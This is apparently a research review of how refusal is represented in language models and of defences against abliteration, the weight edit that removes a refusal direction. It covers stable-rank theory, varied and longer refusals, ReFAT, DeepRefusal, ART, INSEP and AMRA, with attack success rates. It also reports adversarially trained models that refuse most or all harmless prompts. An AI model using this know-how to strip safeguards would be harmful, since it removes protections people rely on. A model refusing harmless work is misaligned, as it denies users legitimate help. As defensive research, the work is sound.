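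It would also help to test the estimator on a case with a known answer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* measured how much of the refusal direction lies within a three-dimensional subspace that represents moral content, and checked the method on directions already known to carry moral content. At the token where OLMo-3 is about to reply, these known directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while random directions with matching variance could score as high as 0.56. The activations there have only about 15 effective dimensions, so almost any direction overlaps with a three-dimensional subspace by about √(3/15), or 0.45. Without this check, a low score at that token could have been mistaken for evidence that refusal is separate from moral content. For refusal, a suitable check might be a small model trained to refuse in response to either of two independent signals.

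None of the measures discussed here has passed a test of this kind. Labunets relates stable rank to the effect of an ablation, but only within one small model and on the prompts used to estimate the direction. Sharma and colleagues use new prompts and random subspaces, but they predict side effects between categories, not the number of directions that must be removed. Wollschläger and colleagues test their count by ablating directions sampled from each cone, but this requires the search that an advance measurement was supposed to replace. For now, an auditor can treat a low stable rank as a reason to test a model's refusal more closely, but a high one is no evidence that the model would withstand the removal of a single direction.

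## Why is refusal concentrated, and can training spread it out?

Labunets measured activations in OLMo-2-1B and found stable ranks of only about 1 to 3, although harmful prompts cover many subjects. Labunets attributes this to the refusals in the training data, which tend to open with the same few words. If most begin with "I'm sorry", training pushes the model's activations in nearly the same direction whatever the prompt is about. Developers might therefore make refusal harder to remove by varying the openings.

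### How the first word shapes the gradient

A model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation h with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Let these vectors be the columns of a matrix W, and let p be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the tokens. Suppose the model is learning from a refusal that opens with token r. The gradient of the training loss for that token, with respect to h, is

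g = Wp − w_r

where w_r is the vector for token r and Wp is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Training works against the gradient, so it pushes h towards w_r and away from the words that the model would otherwise have used. If every refusal opens with "I", the push towards w_r is the same for every example.

Labunets measures how varied the openings are using a matrix E with one row per refusal and one column per token. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere, so the squared length of a column is the number of refusals that open with its token. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns are perpendicular and these counts are the squared singular values of E.

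For N refusals, the counts add up to N. If the commonest opening occurs c times, dividing the sum by the largest count gives

stable rank of E = N / c = 1 / (share of the commonest opening)

The stable rank depends only on how frequent the most common opening is. If 80% of refusals open the same way, the stable rank is 1.25, and if ten openings are equally common, it is 10. If half the refusals begin with "I" and the rest all begin differently from one another, it is 2. Adding a few rare openings to a repetitive dataset therefore barely changes the stable rank.

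The gradients can be much less varied than the openings, because they also contain Wp. Suppose that before training the model would open every reply with "Here", and that all token vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Each gradient is then the vector for "Here" minus the vector for the refusal's first token. With m equally common openings, the stable rank of the gradients is

2m / (m + 1)

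The stable rank is 1 for a single opening and 1.82 for ten. It never reaches 2, however varied the refusals are, because every gradient contains the same push away from "Here". Labunets similarly found that in OLMo-2-1B the stable rank of the last layer's gradients soon levelled off as openings became more varied.

### From the last layer to the middle

Refusal directions usually come from middle layers, so the concentration has to persist from the last layer back to those layers. Training computes the gradients of earlier layers by multiplying those of later layers by a matrix J, which describes how a small change in a layer's input alters its output. Labunets proves that if J is the same for every prompt, this multiplication can raise or lower the stable rank of the gradients by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of J's largest singular value to its smallest.

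The stable rank does not change if κ is 1, but if κ is 2 it can change by a factor of up to 4 per layer, or more than 65,000 over eight layers. That limit is too loose to be useful, and in a real transformer J also differs from prompt to prompt, so Labunets measured what happens.

Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that OLMo-2-1B refused with a reply beginning with "I", paired them with short refusals that had between 1 and 16 different first tokens, and computed the gradients without changing the model. More varied openings generally gave gradients with a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers. As the gradients propagated back from the last layer to layer 7, their stable rank increased by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5.

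A gradient only approximates how training changes an activation, because training changes activations indirectly, by adjusting the weights. Labunets therefore took one tiny training step on each example and recorded how the activations moved. At layer 7, the main axis of this movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Training on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while training on random English words moved them the opposite way.

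This only partly supports the explanation, since a similarity of 0.56 still means an angle of 56 degrees. The model also already refused these prompts, so training it to open with almost any other word would make refusal less likely. Labunets found no refusal direction in the base version of OLMo-2-1B, which had learned only to predict text. This is better evidence that the direction comes from later training, but the base version hardly refused anything, so an ablation had little refusal to remove.

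### Teaching a model to refuse in different words

Labunets then tested whether varied openings make refusal harder to remove. Labunets trained separate copies of OLMo-2-1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model originally answered, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. Training stopped once a copy refused at least 60% of the questions, and Labunets then ablated that copy's difference-in-means direction.

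Copies trained on more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation lowered their refusal rate less. Labunets followed two of the copies through training. The largest drop caused by ablation was 55 percentage points for the copy trained on 8 openings and 37.5 for the copy trained on 16, a difference of seven of the 40 questions.

Variety may not be the only cause. The copies needed different amounts of training to reach the 60% mark, and ablation became less effective as training continued. Labunets again removed only one direction, estimated from the test questions, so an editor might only need to remove two or three directions to overcome varied openings.

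The experiment also used only one small model, which was trained on isolated examples to refuse harmless questions. Developers mix refusals with a much larger amount of ordinary data, and often also use preference training or reinforcement learning, which this theory does not cover. Labunets concludes that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence on their own.

### Longer refusals

Another way to make refusals less uniform is to change their structure. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write responses to 4,289 harmful prompts, each consisting of a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for refusing. They fine-tuned three models on these examples and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

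They then estimated new refusal directions for each fine-tuned model and removed the one that lowered refusal most while keeping at least 70% of replies coherent. The table gives the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused:

| Model | Original | Original, edited | Longer refusals | Longer refusals, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
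| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

Fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Removing the direction then lowered them by about 5 more points in the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with about 1 point in the original models. Abu Shairah and colleagues infer that refusal had become more intertwined with general ability.

They also conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over several dimensions, but they did not count the dimensions or remove several directions at once. They base this conclusion on the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edit reduced this distance by 38% in the original model but only 13% in the fine-tuned one.

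Distance cannot be the whole explanation, though. After the edit, the distance was 83.3 in the original Llama-2-7B and 61.0 in the fine-tuned version, yet the fine-tuned version refused over four times as many questions.

Under Labunets's theory, one possible explanation is that the first words vary a great deal because each overview begins by naming its own topic. Another is that a longer refusal starts much like a helpful answer and declines only later, so a direction estimated at the end of the prompt may miss part of the decision. In that case, refusal could still be one-dimensional.

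Some of the benefit may also come from the extra safety training, since the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same prompts with short refusals. The judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so it may have counted a harmless overview as a refusal even if the model never declined.

### Training while the direction is missing

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns, but finding a single attack prompt can take thousands of runs of the model. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), Lei Yu, Virginie Do and colleagues argue that such attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction. Instead of searching for prompts, their method, ReFAT, uses less compute by ablating that direction during training and teaching the model to refuse anyway. According to Young, ReFAT reduced the success rate of ablation on Llama-3-8B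 from 53% to 10%.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), by Yuanbo Xie, Yingjie Zhang and colleagues, describes *DeepRefusal*, a method that estimates a refusal direction once and then ablates it at random across the layers during fine-tuning. The model has to rebuild the missing signal or refuse in some other way. The training data also include replies that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal. Young puts the reduction in attack success at about 95%, which would lower a rate of 80% to 4%.

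In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), Kuo, Yadav and Smith train models to resist the weight edit itself. At each step, their method, ART, estimates a new direction, simulates its removal, and changes the original weights so that the edited model is less likely to produce harmful text. This lowered attack success from 93% to 49% on a model with no other defence. On two models that already had defences against harmful fine-tuning, attack success fell from 80% to 64% and from 76% to 55%.

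We cannot tell from these success rates how many dimensions refusal has after training. The model may have learned a second signal that can trigger refusal without the first, or it may have moved a single signal to where the edit no longer removes it.

### Making the direction hard to find

INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026, tries to stop an editor from finding a useful direction in the first place. It measures how well harmful and harmless prompts separate along the difference-in-means direction:

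d = (difference between the two means)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the means are 4 apart and each variance is 1, d is 16/2, or 8. Moving the means to 1 apart lowers d to 0.5. Because d is divided by the variances, the model cannot lower it just by shrinking its activations.

At each training step, INSEP selects the prompts that are currently easiest to separate and adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce d. Other terms in the training loss preserve the original model's refusals and helpful answers. The trained model can still refuse, but the usual estimate of the refusal direction carries little information about how it refuses.

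This doesn't necessarily increase the number of dimensions. Suppose a model refuses whenever its signal along one direction is above 1 or below −1. Half the harmful prompts are at 2, the other half are at −2, and harmless prompts are at 0. Harmful and harmless prompts both average 0, so the difference in means is zero. The model still uses only one direction to refuse, and removing it would end refusal.

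*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026), by Nathan Truong, has a similar aim but needs no fine-tuning. Its method, AMRA, changes the weights to disguise the refusal signal and adjusts the later parts of the network that use it. Truong points out that a developer must apply AMRA before the first release, because anyone who has the original weights can edit those instead. This limitation applies to every defence built into the weights.

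Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each defence three times per model and tested it with five attacks, four of which edit the weights. They scored harm from 0 to 1, and also scored how coherent and direct the replies were and how rarely the model refused harmless prompts. They then multiplied three numbers to get a composite score: 1 minus the harm score, the lowest of the quality scores, and the share of the original MMLU score that the model kept.

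The table covers the defences most relevant to refusal geometry. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations while it learns, is a more general defence.

| Defence | Average harm, Qwen2.5-7B | Lowest quality score, Qwen2.5-7B | Average composite, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
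| ReFAT | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

INSEP had the highest average composite score on all eight models. AMRA had slightly lower harm than INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, but largely because the model often wrote incoherent or evasive replies. Latent adversarial training also had lower harm than INSEP on Llama-3.2-1B, at 0.003, but it made the model refuse 86% of harmless prompts.

ReFAT did worse than no defence on average, which is hard to reconcile with the original result. The two studies used different models and attacks, and Brugere and colleagues retrained every defence with its published default settings, which may not suit every model. When they searched for better settings, the composite scores of most defences rose, by up to 0.32. They also designed both INSEP and the test, so an independent comparison would be useful.

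### Adversarial training can leave refusal low-dimensional

Two studies directly examined how adversarial training changes refusal geometry. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, trained Mistral-7B with R2D2, a method that keeps updating a pool of attack prompts as the model changes. At several points in training, they looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without greatly changing the model's responses to harmless prompts.

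| Training step | Success of fixed attacks | Success of updated attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Layer of best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 23 |
| 100 | 0% | – | 100% | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 0 |

The early versions resisted attacks by refusing everything. At step 50, the model gave no useful answer to any of 60 harmless test prompts. Later versions were more helpful but also easier to attack, especially with prompts fitted to the current version.

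The best direction moved from a late layer to the first one, but the effective rank stayed between 1.23 and 1.27. Lan and colleagues conclude that training reorganised refusal without adding dimensions. The move alone cannot explain resistance to attacks, because ordinary fine-tuning also moved the best direction to an early layer, and attacks on that model still succeeded more than half the time.

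The rank figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Lan and colleagues computed it from difference-in-means directions at several positions, and each direction is an average over prompts. If fraud prompts triggered refusal through one signal and weapons prompts through another, the averages would combine both signals and could still have a rank near 1.

It is also doubtful whether the first-layer direction is a refusal direction in the usual sense. At step 500, deleting it made the model refuse more, and the success rate of the fixed attacks fell from 25% to 0.3%. Deleting three directions raised refusal of harmless prompts from 22.8% to 96.8%. The edit may have disrupted how the model processes prompts in general.

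Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that training made refusal more concentrated. They compared the original Llama-2-7B with two adversarially trained versions. One had learned with disturbances to its input vectors, and the other with disturbances to its residual stream, which is latent adversarial training. They measured the differences between activations for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then ablated each version's own refusal direction:

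| Version of Llama-2-7B | Share of variance in first component | In first two | Refusal after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 54% | 20.4% |
| Disturbed inputs | 44% | 49% | 38.1% |
| Disturbed residual stream | 54% | 74% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated about three quarters of the variance in two components, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal out. After ablation, the trained model kept no more of its refusal behaviour than the original model did.

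Stable rank is 1 divided by the first component's share, so it is about 2.0 in the original, 2.3 with disturbed inputs and 1.9 with a disturbed residual stream. The version with the highest stable rank also kept the most refusal, as Labunets's explanation would predict. But these are only three versions of one model, and the gap between 2.0 and 1.9 is small enough to be due to chance.

### How far does the protection extend?

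A model that resists the removal of one direction may not resist other edits. Young notes that defences aimed at the estimate of a direction may lose their value against edits that don't depend on one. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts their attacks used to estimate the refusal direction largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, and that they did not test attackers who adapt their search to the defended model. INSEP did hold up when they estimated the direction from an unrelated set of prompts.

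Protection against direction removal and protection against fine-tuning are also largely separate. Young reports that direction removal succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against defences designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, compared with 99% without a defence. Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against harmful fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can stop a model from opening with a refusal, however varied its original refusals were. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning of five models lowered the probability that a response opened with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With a defence applied during that fine-tuning, the probability was 0.34–0.77. But developers who release a model's weights cannot make others use such a defence.

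*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) finds that even well-intentioned fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position at which researchers locate the refusal direction. A measurement made at release may therefore not describe versions later fine-tuned for medicine or other specialised uses.

Young cites work by Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues showing that small changes to a test can reverse the conclusion that a defence is durable. A low attack success rate may only mean that one configuration of an attack failed, and anyone who has the weights can keep trying others.
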